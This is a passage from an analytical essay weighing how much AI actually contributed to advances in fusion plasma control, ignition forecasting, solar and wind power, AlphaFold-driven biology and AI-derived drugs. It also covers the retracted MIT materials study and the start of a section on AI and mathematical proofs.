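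In each experiment, a conventional controller started the plasma and then handed over to the network. The researchers accepted errors of up to 5,000 amperes in the plasma's current and 2 cm in its shape. In the main test, the average errors were about 620 amperes and 0.75 cm. The method also produced several advanced plasma shapes and kept two separate plasmas, called droplets, in the chamber for a fifth of a second.

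Degrave and colleagues write that existing methods could probably have stabilized the droplets too, but only with a great deal of work by engineers. The learning program needed only a new starting point and a new scoring formula. AI therefore mostly saved design effort, though the paper does not estimate how many months.

Learned controllers have not replaced conventional ones. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up by Google DeepMind and the TCV team, acknowledged that reinforcement learning had "significant drawbacks" compared with traditional control and reported progress on accuracy and training time. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (August 2026) described precise plasma shaping at TCV with a different neural-network design, but listed routine use as future work.

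DeepMind's model was not necessary for this line of research either. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes another team's use of reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D, the largest American tokamak. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar work on Chinese and South Korean machines, including one Korean paper from 2021, before DeepMind published. Without DeepMind, somebody would probably have built a comparable magnetic controller, though perhaps later.

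### Keeping a plasma from tearing

A fusion plant needs high plasma pressure, but high pressure can make the magnetic field inside the plasma tear and reconnect. This tearing instability can end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to avoid the instability at DIII-D.

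They used two neural networks. One had learned from past DIII-D experiments to predict the plasma's pressure 25 milliseconds ahead and its "tearability", a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to tear. The other was the controller, which adjusted the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. During training it received this reward:

reward = pressure, if tearability is below *k*; otherwise *k* − tearability.

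The controller therefore learned to raise the pressure as long as the predicted risk stayed below the threshold *k*. The researchers tested it under conditions in which tearing is especially common, similar to those planned for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction.

With conventional control and a high pressure target, the plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. With the AI controller and *k* set to 0.5 or 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end. Setting *k* to 0.2 was so conservative that the controller had already cut the heating to the permitted minimum when an instability developed at 5.5 seconds. It could not reduce the heating further, and the plasma disrupted.

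Before the researchers applied AI control, all but one of the session's runs disrupted; afterwards, only two did. One was the cautious run, and in the other the machine lost control of the plasma current for reasons unrelated to the AI.

This is better evidence than most claims about AI and energy have, but the comparison favours the AI controller. The "before" group includes runs in which the plasma tore before the AI had taken over, so early failures could never be counted as failures of the AI. The runs were also few, and the two groups were not run in random order. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

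The size of the improvement depends on what it is compared with. The one stable run without AI had a lower pressure target, so operators could already avoid tearing by accepting worse performance. A 2020 experiment had also used machine learning to adjust only the heating beams. Seo and colleagues reached a higher pressure in harsher conditions, but part of AI's contribution had already come from that simpler system.

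### Forecasting ignition

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 192 laser beams at a target containing a diamond capsule of fusion fuel about a millimetre across. The lasers delivered 2.1 megajoules to the target, and the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to produce more energy than its target received, although the lasers drew far more energy from the grid than the reactions released.

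A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs the facility, had used machine learning to forecast the result. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team predicted a high probability of success. The model combined past experiments with large-scale simulation and statistical learning. According to Imperial College London, it gave a probability of about 50% a week before the shot, much higher than for any earlier design. The published account, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), gives a probability above 70%. One success can't settle which figure was better, since it is only 1.4 times as likely under a 70% forecast as under a 50% one.

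A forecast of ignition contributes to the event only if somebody acts on it, for example by choosing a different target or deciding not to postpone the shot. The forecast in this case concerned a design that the laboratory already had, and the team would presumably have fired the same lasers at the same capsule if it had never calculated the probability. The same kind of model could help cause a later success if designers used it to choose among targets.

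### What magnets and money supplied

The best-funded private project is SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. CFS, which was spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, intends SPARC to be the first magnetic fusion machine to produce more fusion energy than it takes to sustain the reaction. In a post on the company's blog, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) gives five reasons to expect success: decades of tokamak research, a conservative design, magnets that have passed their tests, computer models that agree with real data, and many possible ways to operate the machine. AI is not one of the five, although CFS advertises its AI partnerships elsewhere.

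Outside experts' main doubt about CFS was whether it could build the magnets. A successful test of a large prototype magnet in 2021 led to $1.8 billion of investment. CFS had raised almost $3 billion by January 2026 (POWER Magazine, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Siemens, NVIDIA Will Develop Fusion Digital Twin*) and raised another $1 billion in July (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). The company also builds on Alcator C-Mod, an older MIT tokamak that ran its final experiments in 2016 (Graziano, 2026, *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*).

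AI work at CFS is still mostly preparation. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a partnership to simulate SPARC's plasma, search for good operating plans and train controllers that could spread the exhaust heat over the walls. CFS already uses the simulator, TORAX, daily, and a manager there credits it with saving "countless hours". But TORAX is a physics simulator that can incorporate AI models, not an AI model itself, so some of the time saved is due to an AI company's physics software rather than to AI. Google has also invested in CFS, so it has a financial interest in the project's reputation.

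In October 2026, CFS took on a larger project with Google DeepMind, the chipmaker Nvidia and four American national laboratories. They want to build a digital twin, a computer model of SPARC that learns from each run and forecasts the next in under 20 minutes. Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*, notes that the 20-minute forecast is still a goal. SPARC is unfinished, and the team will first test its methods on an existing machine.

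Any gain in simulation speed may come from faster computing rather than AI. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work* (2026), Nvidia cut one large fusion simulation from four months to just over four days by using new software and 60 graphics processors in place of 60 conventional systems. The comparison is between two kinds of hardware, so it does not measure how much AI helped physicists. The AI boom contributed indirectly by helping to pay for the development of such chips.

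### "AI delivered fusion"

No company has yet sold electricity from fusion, so it is too early to say that AI delivered fusion power. That claim could eventually mean that AI made fusion possible, brought it forward by some years, or improved one component, and each of these needs different evidence.

Nothing achieved so far shows that AI made fusion possible. The ignition shot would very probably have worked without the forecast, and conventional controllers start and run tokamaks every day. The claim could become true if a future plant had to run so close to instability that only a learned controller could hold the plasma. To show this, operators would have to try the best conventional controller under the same conditions and see it fail repeatedly. Even then, AI would be one necessary part among many, and it would be just as accurate to say that the magnets made fusion possible.

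Hephaestus, a London company, comes close to claiming an enabling role for AI. In *Hephaestus Exits Stealth Having Raised $17.2M to Supply Rare-Earth-Free HTS Superconductors*, the company says its AI searched the possible tokamak designs and identified an inverted D-shaped plasma as the most promising for cheap power. Physicists already knew this shape well. One of them, Antoine Pochelon, produced many of the founding results during decades in Lausanne and later joined the company. Hephaestus's more interesting claim is that its AI has found new superconductors that need no rare earths, which could make magnets much cheaper, though the company has so far made them only at laboratory scale.

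AI brings fusion forward only if it speeds up whatever is causing the delay. Suppose a machine's magnets will be ready in 2027, and its control software would be ready in 2026 without AI or in 2025 with it. AI makes the software ready a year earlier, but the machine starts in 2027 either way. In a Commonwealth Fusion Systems press release (2026), the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said that digital twins would "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks". That would bring a power plant forward only if those experiments, rather than construction, licensing or the supply of parts, were delaying it.

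SPARC's schedule shows no acceleration yet. In October 2025, Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to turn it on fully in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). A year later, Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión* reported that the company was aiming for 2027. AI may have prevented a longer delay, but showing this would require a schedule made before the AI work began, with the tasks AI shortened separated from the rest.

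There is good evidence that AI has reduced the work of designing plasma controllers and, in a few experiments at DIII-D, has kept a high-pressure plasma stable where the conventional controller failed.

### Solar power and Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building a plane fell by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Many products have since followed a similar pattern, now called Wright's law:

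cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting production)^(−*b*).

Each doubling reduces costs by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*), so costs fall faster when *b* is larger. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling since the 1970s, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32.

Suppose panels cost 10 cents per watt when the world has produced 3,000 gigawatts of them. After two more doublings, to 12,000 gigawatts, the law projects

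10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 cents.

An actual price of 6 cents, 0.4 cents below the central projection of 6.4, would give little reason to credit AI, because nobody knows the future rate exactly. If the rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 15% and 25% per doubling, the projection ranges from 7.2 down to 5.6 cents. The price would have to fall below 5.6 cents, about 12% under the central projection, before there was much reason to look for a new cause, whether AI or something else.

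AI could also cut costs without pushing the price below the curve. If it helped companies find sites and obtain permits faster, they would install more panels each year and reach 12,000 gigawatts sooner. The price at that point would still be 6.4 cents, but it would come earlier. The historical decline is also the sum of many improvements, such as thinner silicon wafers and more efficient cells. If AI supplied the next one, the price might keep falling at its usual rate when it would otherwise have levelled off. In both cases, subtracting the actual price from the projected one would show no contribution from AI.

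Timing alone can lead people to credit AI with a change that has another cause. The International Energy Agency reported that the market price of solar panels fell by almost half in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Oversupply explains the fall much better than AI does. Chinese manufacturers had expanded for years with the help of cheap loans and other state support, and had built far more factories than the market needed. Prices therefore fell faster than production costs, and large manufacturers were soon losing money.

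Wright's law also does not show why costs fall. Larger factories make panels more cheaply, but cheaper panels also attract more buyers, which makes larger factories worth building. Subsidies sped up both processes, first in countries such as Germany that paid generously for solar electricity and later in China. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers could compare factories that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late, as they could with employers.

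### How many years of progress arrived at once?

The research group AI Impacts measures breaks in a trend, which it calls discontinuities, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The size of a break is the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. In the group's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year, and a new development has now brought it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it came 95 years early.

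AI Impacts records breaks in which progress arrives at least ten years ahead of trend. That is a demanding standard for the solar example. If production doubles every three years, a price 12% below the projection arrives less than two years early. To be ten years early, panels would have to cost about 3 cents when the projected price was 6.4 cents.

How far a development is ahead of its trend depends on the trend one assumes, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says that researchers chose the past rate by judgement. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for instance, was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth rate had been rising. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that the group also excludes cases in which a quantity rises from zero, because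 any first step would count as infinitely many years of progress. The first fusion plant to sell electricity would be such a case, so the measure could not show whether AI had sped it up.

In 1987 researchers found a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen that superconducts at temperatures that would have taken another 140 years to reach at the previous rate of progress. The magnets in SPARC, a fusion machine, use superconductors from the same family. Such a large break from the trend shows that something new had happened, but one has to read the history to learn that it was a new class of ceramics. It also took 34 years to get from that compound to CFS's successful prototype, so a sudden advance in one component need not produce a sudden advance in the whole machine.

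A smooth trend is weak evidence against an AI contribution, because important inventions can also leave no break. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in American syphilis deaths after the introduction of penicillin. It also found none in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the current AI boom, won a major competition in 2012, although that comparison had only two earlier years of data. The group deliberately looked for trends likely to contain breaks, yet 18 of the 38 it studied had no break of ten years or more.

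### Wind forecasts and the grid

Wind farms offer a more direct measurement. In 2019 Google and DeepMind reported that machine learning had raised the value of Google's wind power by about 20%. They had trained a neural network on weather forecasts and turbine records to predict output 36 hours ahead for wind farms in the central United States with 700 megawatts of capacity. The operators could then promise deliveries to the grid in advance, and power that arrives on schedule is often worth more.

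The 20% figure measures the increase in the electricity's value, not in the amount produced. The baseline also makes AI's contribution look unusually large, because it assumes no advance commitments to deliver electricity. Operators had used conventional forecasts for years. If such a forecast would already have raised the value by 15%, AI would have raised it from 115% to 120% of the baseline, a gain of about 4%. A fair test would compare the revenue from both forecasts, using the same weather data and the same rules for making commitments.

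AI is also entering grid planning. According to ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026), Brookhaven National Laboratory and Amazon's cloud division said in July 2026 that they would expand GridSearch, a project that speeds up the simulations engineers use before connecting a new power plant. Faster simulations will connect plants sooner only if the simulations are causing the delay, rather than missing power lines or slow permits.

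### Power plants built for AI

AI also affects energy supply through its demand for electricity. Google has agreed to buy power from the plant CFS plans in Virginia, and POWER Magazine reports that technology companies see fusion as a way to supply data centers. If such a contract persuades investors to fund the plant, AI will have helped get it built, even if no AI system ever controls its plasma.

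This demand counts as a contribution from AI as a technology, in the same sense that spending on data centers adds to GDP. It does not show that AI solved a problem in energy, because an aluminium smelter that signed the same contract would have the same effect without advancing fusion science. The demand also can't be attributed to a particular model, because a data center can run whichever model its customers want, along with ordinary cloud services.

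The baseline is hard to establish here too. A new plant beside a data center adds to the country's supply only to the extent that its turbines and engineers would not have gone to another project. If the developer buys 1,000 megawatts of turbines and other power companies would have bought 600 megawatts of them, the data center adds 400 megawatts of capacity.

AI's electricity demand may also favour different power plants from the ones people expect. Fermi, an American developer, is building a site with gas turbines and four planned nuclear reactors. Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Returns To Fermi As Reactor Timelines Slip Further Away* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Fermi announced a large customer, identified in press reports as Amazon, that had committed to an initial 600 megawatts from 2027. Most of the turbines were on site or in transit, though none of Fermi's own equipment was running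 at the end of September. The company originally planned to start a reactor in 2032, but now expects to start one a year from 2034 to 2037.

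## Medicine and laboratory science: AlphaFold and AI-designed drugs

Economists who study jobs or growth seldom know which AI systems people used or when they started, but they know both for AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures. Google DeepMind released it in July 2021, and biologists everywhere could use its results from the same day.

### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and may cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). In half a century, researchers had found the shapes of about 130,000 different proteins, fewer than 0.1% of those whose sequence they knew.

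AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, mainly by comparing related proteins across many species to work out which amino acids probably lie close together. Every two years, research teams compete to predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. Up to 2016, the winners' average score rarely passed 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. The judges had long treated a score of about 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

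Without AlphaFold, biologists would still have had some predicted structures. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published a rival program, RoseTTAFold, in July 2021, the same week that DeepMind published AlphaFold's method. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, and it drew on ideas that DeepMind had already presented in public, so it might have come later if DeepMind had done nothing. Studies of AlphaFold's release therefore measure what happened when biologists got good predicted structures, which overstates DeepMind's own contribution because somebody else would probably have supplied such structures within a few years.

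### Did biologists study different proteins?

Hill and Stein compared proteins instead of people. About 8% of the well-documented proteins they started from already had an experimentally solved structure when AlphaFold came out, so its predictions added little for those proteins but gave new information about the rest. They used difference-in-differences, but compared growth rates instead of absolute changes because the solved proteins had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each. They left out papers that report structures, since they wanted to know what other biologists did with the predictions. Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates before AlphaFold. Afterward, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to solved ones, and by 35% to 40% in 2024 alone.

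This is good evidence that the direction of research changed, as Hill and Stein describe it, but it doesn't show that biologists did more research. Going by their averages, papers were split roughly equally between solved and unsolved proteins. A paper that moved from solved to unsolved proteins counts twice, like a young worker who changed occupations, because it lowers one total and raises the other. If 5 in every 100 papers moved, papers on unsolved proteins would rise 22% relative to those on solved proteins, with no additional papers.

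Hill and Stein also checked whether the papers cited AlphaFold. By 2024 about 2% of protein papers did, and papers on unsolved proteins did so about 50% more often than the others, which is consistent with an AlphaFold effect. But if AlphaFold had raised research on unsolved proteins by 35%, the attributable fraction would be 26% of those papers (0.35 ÷ 1.35), and far fewer cite it. Many users probably don't cite it, as Hill and Stein suggest, and some papers build on earlier ones that used a prediction. Another cause that began at about the same time could also explain part of the difference.

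Experimenters also changed which proteins they studied. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) examined 245,396 structures in the public Protein Data Bank. The share of novel proteins in experimenters' projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold 2. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the projected trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold, with no clear break in the others. As with solar prices, the 4.4-point estimate assumes that the past trend would have continued, but a falling share has to level off eventually.

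Hill and Stein found that researchers kept depositing new experimental structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold, although many people had expected it to replace experiments. Researchers did change how they analyzed their data. The most common way to interpret X-ray data from a protein crystal is to start from the known structure of a similar protein. Among structures of proteins with no similar predecessor, just under half had used this method before AlphaFold, and that share then rose by 21 percentage points. AlphaFold's predictions could now serve as the starting structure.

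### Scientists who used AlphaFold

A third study, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*, matched structural biologists whose work built on AlphaFold 2 with non-users who had similar publication records, fields and locations. The users submitted 45% to 49% more protein structures but published only 2.5% more papers.

These results and the steady total that Hill and Stein found could both be right. Sun and colleagues report that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024. If the scientists who deposited those structures produced 45% more than they otherwise would have, the total would be only about 7% higher, which is easy to miss in a series that varies from quarter to quarter. Alternatively, energetic, well-funded laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold first and would have produced more anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson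 acknowledge that matching cannot rule this out.

The evidence on medical use depends on whether one counts citations by paper or by researcher and laboratory. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold received no more clinical citations than their peers. Google DeepMind (2025) reports the first result in a sentence that does not mention the second. DeepMind supported the study, although Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the method. Innovation Growth Lab calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

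Hill and Stein also looked for an effect on early drug research. They counted published tests of whether candidate molecules bind to a protein and found no shift toward proteins whose structure AlphaFold had revealed. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. Still, the result is plausible, because a protein's shape is of limited use to a drug company until someone shows that the protein matters in a disease.

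### What "AI-discovered" can mean

Drug developers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. They find or design a molecule that acts on it, then test that molecule in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials check safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for the right dose and signs of benefit in a modest number of patients, and phase 3 trials test the benefit in larger groups. Regulators then decide whether to approve the drug.

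People call a drug "AI-discovered" when AI had a large part in any of the early steps. A writer can make the claim much clearer by stating whether AI chose the target, designed the molecule, or proposed a new use for an existing drug. The three best-known cases differ in which of these AI did.

| Step | Rentosertib (lung fibrosis) | Baricitinib (COVID-19) | Zasocitinib (psoriasis) |
|---|---|---|---|
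| Choosing the target | AI ranking, with filters set by people | AI-assisted search | Known from earlier research |
| Designing the molecule | Generative AI and chemists | Already an arthritis drug | Physics-based computation and chemists |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Conventional | Mostly done for arthritis | Conventional |
| Trials | Phase 3 began in 2026 | Phase 3 succeeded | Phase 3 succeeded |
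| Approval | None | United States, 2022 | Application still planned in July 2026 |

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib best fits the label "AI-designed drug", since AI played a large part in choosing both its target and its structure. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Approved drugs can slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

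Insilico's software PandaOmics ranked possible targets using patient data and scientific texts. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes how people narrowed the search with filters, such as those for kinases (a family of enzymes) and for targets likely to yield a new, patentable molecule. The selected target was a kinase called TNIK. A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months, and that the drug was safe and tolerable in a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy participants.

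*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. Seventeen were randomly assigned to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and similar shares of patients had side effects in every group. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml on placebo.

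The difference of 118.7 ml would matter to patients if confirmed, since *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the smallest important change at about 80 ml. But with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. Combining them gives a rough interval of −11 to 249 ml for the difference, so chance could still explain it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls 98.4 ml a statistically significant improvement "versus placebo", but that figure is the change from the patients' starting level.

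A larger trial should settle whether the drug works. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced a 52-week, placebo-controlled study of 320 patients. The first patient received a dose in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial's leader, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, so patients are unlikely to get the drug before 2029.

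Even a clear success would not settle what AI added. Xu said that TNIK "had never previously been linked to fibrosis". That may be true of the disease itself, but in 2014 Jiyeon Kim and colleagues reported in *PLoS ONE* that a TNIK inhibitor blocked a change in lung cancer cells that fibrosis researchers also study. Somebody might have followed that lead without AI, though nobody seems to have done so. Kim's inhibitor also shows that chemists could make molecules against TNIK by conventional means. There is therefore a stronger case for crediting AI with the choice of target than with making a TNIK inhibitor possible.

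The time saved is easier to estimate. *TechBio 3.0* gives three to five years as the usual time for the work that took Insilico 18 months, which suggests a saving of 1.5 to 3.5 years. The steps in drug development follow one another, so time saved early on should bring the drug forward by about as much, whereas faster software doesn't bring a fusion machine forward if the project is waiting for magnets. But the 18 months is the company's own figure, and an industry average is a poor guide to how long this project would have taken without AI.

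### Baricitinib and zasocitinib

Baricitinib was already an approved arthritis drug when the pandemic began. In February 2020, Peter Richardson and colleagues at BenevolentAI, a London company, proposed it in *The Lancet* as a treatment for the new coronavirus. They had searched the company's knowledge graph, a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases built partly with machine learning. They wanted an approved drug that blocks AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. Six approved drugs blocked it strongly, and baricitinib looked much easier to tolerate than the cancer drugs among them.

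The evidence that baricitinib helps patients is far better than the evidence that rentosertib does. The British RECOVERY trial randomized 8,156 hospitalized patients. Within 28 days, 12% of those offered baricitinib had died, compared with 14% of those given usual care alone. The US Food and Drug Administration approved baricitinib in May 2022 for hospitalized adults with COVID-19 who need oxygen or breathing support.

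AI suggested an existing drug here, and the reason behind its suggestion may not be the reason the drug works. Baricitinib also calms the immune system, which is why doctors prescribe it for arthritis, and in severe COVID-19 the immune reaction does much of the damage. By June 2020, results for the steroid dexamethasone, which researchers had chosen without AI, showed that calming this reaction saves lives. Doctors were also trying other drugs of baricitinib's type. Somebody would very likely have tested baricitinib anyway, so the AI search probably brought the trials forward by some months, which could still have saved many lives in a pandemic.

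People who call zasocitinib an AI drug are stretching the term to cover physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. The biotech company Nimbus developed the drug with Schrödinger, a software company, and later sold it to the Japanese drug maker Takeda. Schrödinger's software simulates the forces between atoms to estimate how much more tightly one version of a molecule will bind than another. At room temperature, a difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole in binding energy makes the binding roughly ten times stronger, so small improvements in the estimate are valuable. These calculations are based on physics, whereas a machine-learning model like AlphaFold learns patterns from examples. Companies often combine the two methods.

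Zasocitinib has done well in two phase 3 trials. RTTNews reports that in one, with 1,108 participants, psoriasis improved by at least 90% within 16 weeks in more than half of the patients on the drug. It beat both a placebo and an older pill. In the other trial it beat Sotyktu, according to BioWorld. AJMC (2026) reported in July 2026 that Takeda still planned to submit its data to regulators.

Comparing zasocitinib with Sotyktu is a better test of what the computational design added than comparing it with a placebo. Sotyktu acts on the same target, TYK2, and its makers had already shown that a pill could treat psoriasis this way. Patients would have had Sotyktu without zasocitinib, so at most the difference between the two drugs can be credited to the computation and to the chemists who chose which molecules to simulate and make.

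### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), an analysis by the consultancy BCG, found that 24 molecules from AI-focused biotech companies had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 and that 21 of them had succeeded. This 88% success rate compares with historical averages of roughly 40% to 65%. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, a rate similar to that of other drugs, but it is based on only about ten molecules.

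Chance alone probably doesn't explain the phase 1 result. With 21 successes out of 24, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%, so even its lower end is just above the historical range. In phase 2, with 4 successes out of 10, the interval runs from 12% to 74%, which is consistent with AI having almost any effect on success rates.

The phase 1 figure has other problems. Companies that want an early success can choose targets that others have already shown to be safe, as with TYK2. AI companies' early pipelines also contained many existing drugs proposed for new uses, and a drug that people already take rarely turns out to be unsafe in phase 1. Molecules are classified by the kind of company that developed them, so one can count even if AI did little of the work, while the historical average includes molecules from large drug companies that use AI. Companies also decide for themselves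 whether to move on to phase 2, and a start-up whose value depends on having a drug in trials has good reason to continue.

A higher phase 1 pass rate may not yield more drugs. Suppose 50 of 100 conventional molecules pass phase 1 and 40% of those pass phase 2, which leaves 20. If AI raises the number passing phase 1 to 88 and the 38 additional molecules are safe but ineffective, 20 still remain after phase 2, and the phase 2 success rate falls to 23%. Ten molecules are far too few to distinguish 23% from 40%.

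A better comparison would match each AI-derived molecule with a conventional one that entered trials in the same year, for the same disease and with an equally familiar target. It should also count drugs with AI-chosen targets separately from those with AI-designed molecules, because a drug aimed at the wrong target usually fails in phase 2, when patients don't improve, while a badly designed molecule may fail earlier.

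### No clinical trial tests whether AI was needed

A randomized trial can show that a drug works because it assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo, but the method used to discover the drug is not randomized, so the trial cannot measure AI's contribution. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial would give the same result if a chemist had designed the same molecule without AI.

To test AI's contribution in the same way, researchers would have to randomly assign drug projects to teams with and without AI and count the approved drugs. If one project in ten normally succeeds, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 200 projects in each group and well over a decade. A company could more easily randomize a single step. It could give half of its new targets to chemists with a generative model and half to equally good chemists without one, then record how long each team takes to find a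 molecule that passes the same laboratory tests. That would measure AI's effect on design, but not whether more patients eventually get a useful drug.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to provide this kind of evidence. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for inventing materials. The company had supposedly assigned teams at random to three waves, starting in May 2022, so that scientists who already had the tool could be compared with those still waiting for it. According to the paper, scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company built 17% more product prototypes. The paper also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

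The design explains much of the paper's appeal. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better scientists adopted AI first, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could not rule out for AlphaFold. The author was a doctoral student at MIT, and two of its leading economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. The findings supported neither Acemoglu's doubts about AI's productivity nor Autor's hope that it would narrow inequality, which may have made the findings seem more credible. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that a witness cited the paper in congressional testimony within weeks.

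In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the tool, which he thought sounded too good for 2022. He also wondered why a company that had it would keep quiet. The two economists looked into the matter and took it to MIT's disciplinary committee. That May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the preprint to be withdrawn and said the author was no longer at MIT.

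MIT has not published its findings, citing privacy rules. Dugan and Lahart write that the student appears to have invented the entire study. He told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. Corning and 3M, two of the few companies large enough to fit the study's description, denied running the experiment or giving him data. The number of teams of scientists also changed between drafts, from 421 in an early one to 221 in a later one.

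Specialists might have caught the problems sooner. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, by a materials scientist in The BS Detector, lists several, including the improbable range of materials the laboratory worked on and a measure of novelty that makes little sense when applied to both metals and plastics. Every outcome was also clear and significant, which is rare in real workplaces. But the writer admits to having skipped the paper when it first appeared, because the result seemed unsurprising.

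Randomization protects against confounders only if the experiment took place, and readers of this paper could not check that it had, because they had neither the company's name nor the data. Anyone can download the Protein Data Bank and recount the structures behind the AlphaFold studies, and regulators can inspect the patient records behind a drug application. Nobody outside Insilico can check the 18 months it reports for rentosertib, so that figure deserves less confidence than the trial results, although there is no sign that it is wrong.

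Companies often have good reasons to keep such data confidential, but they could still let a second economist rerun the analysis on their premises, or at least confirm to a journal that the experiment happened. Without such a check, readers have to trust the author, however detailed the study is. Any forecast that relied on the 44% figure needs another source, though the affair doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

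## Mathematics: who solved the Navier–Stokes problem

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to attribute a result to an AI system. Readers can check a proof themselves, whereas readers of the MIT materials paper had to trust its author. Many mathematicians now also write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The result has a date, and if an AI system worked on it, somebody probably has a log of the prompts and outputs.

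In September 2026, mathematicians argued publicly over a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Lean, a program that checks proofs, had verified it, so few people doubted that it was correct. They disagreed about where the ideas had come from and who should get credit for them, which checking a proof cannot establish.

### Erdős problems that already had answers

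The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists them as open or solved. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the problems listed as open. GPT-5 had found these solutions in published papers that Bloom did not know about.

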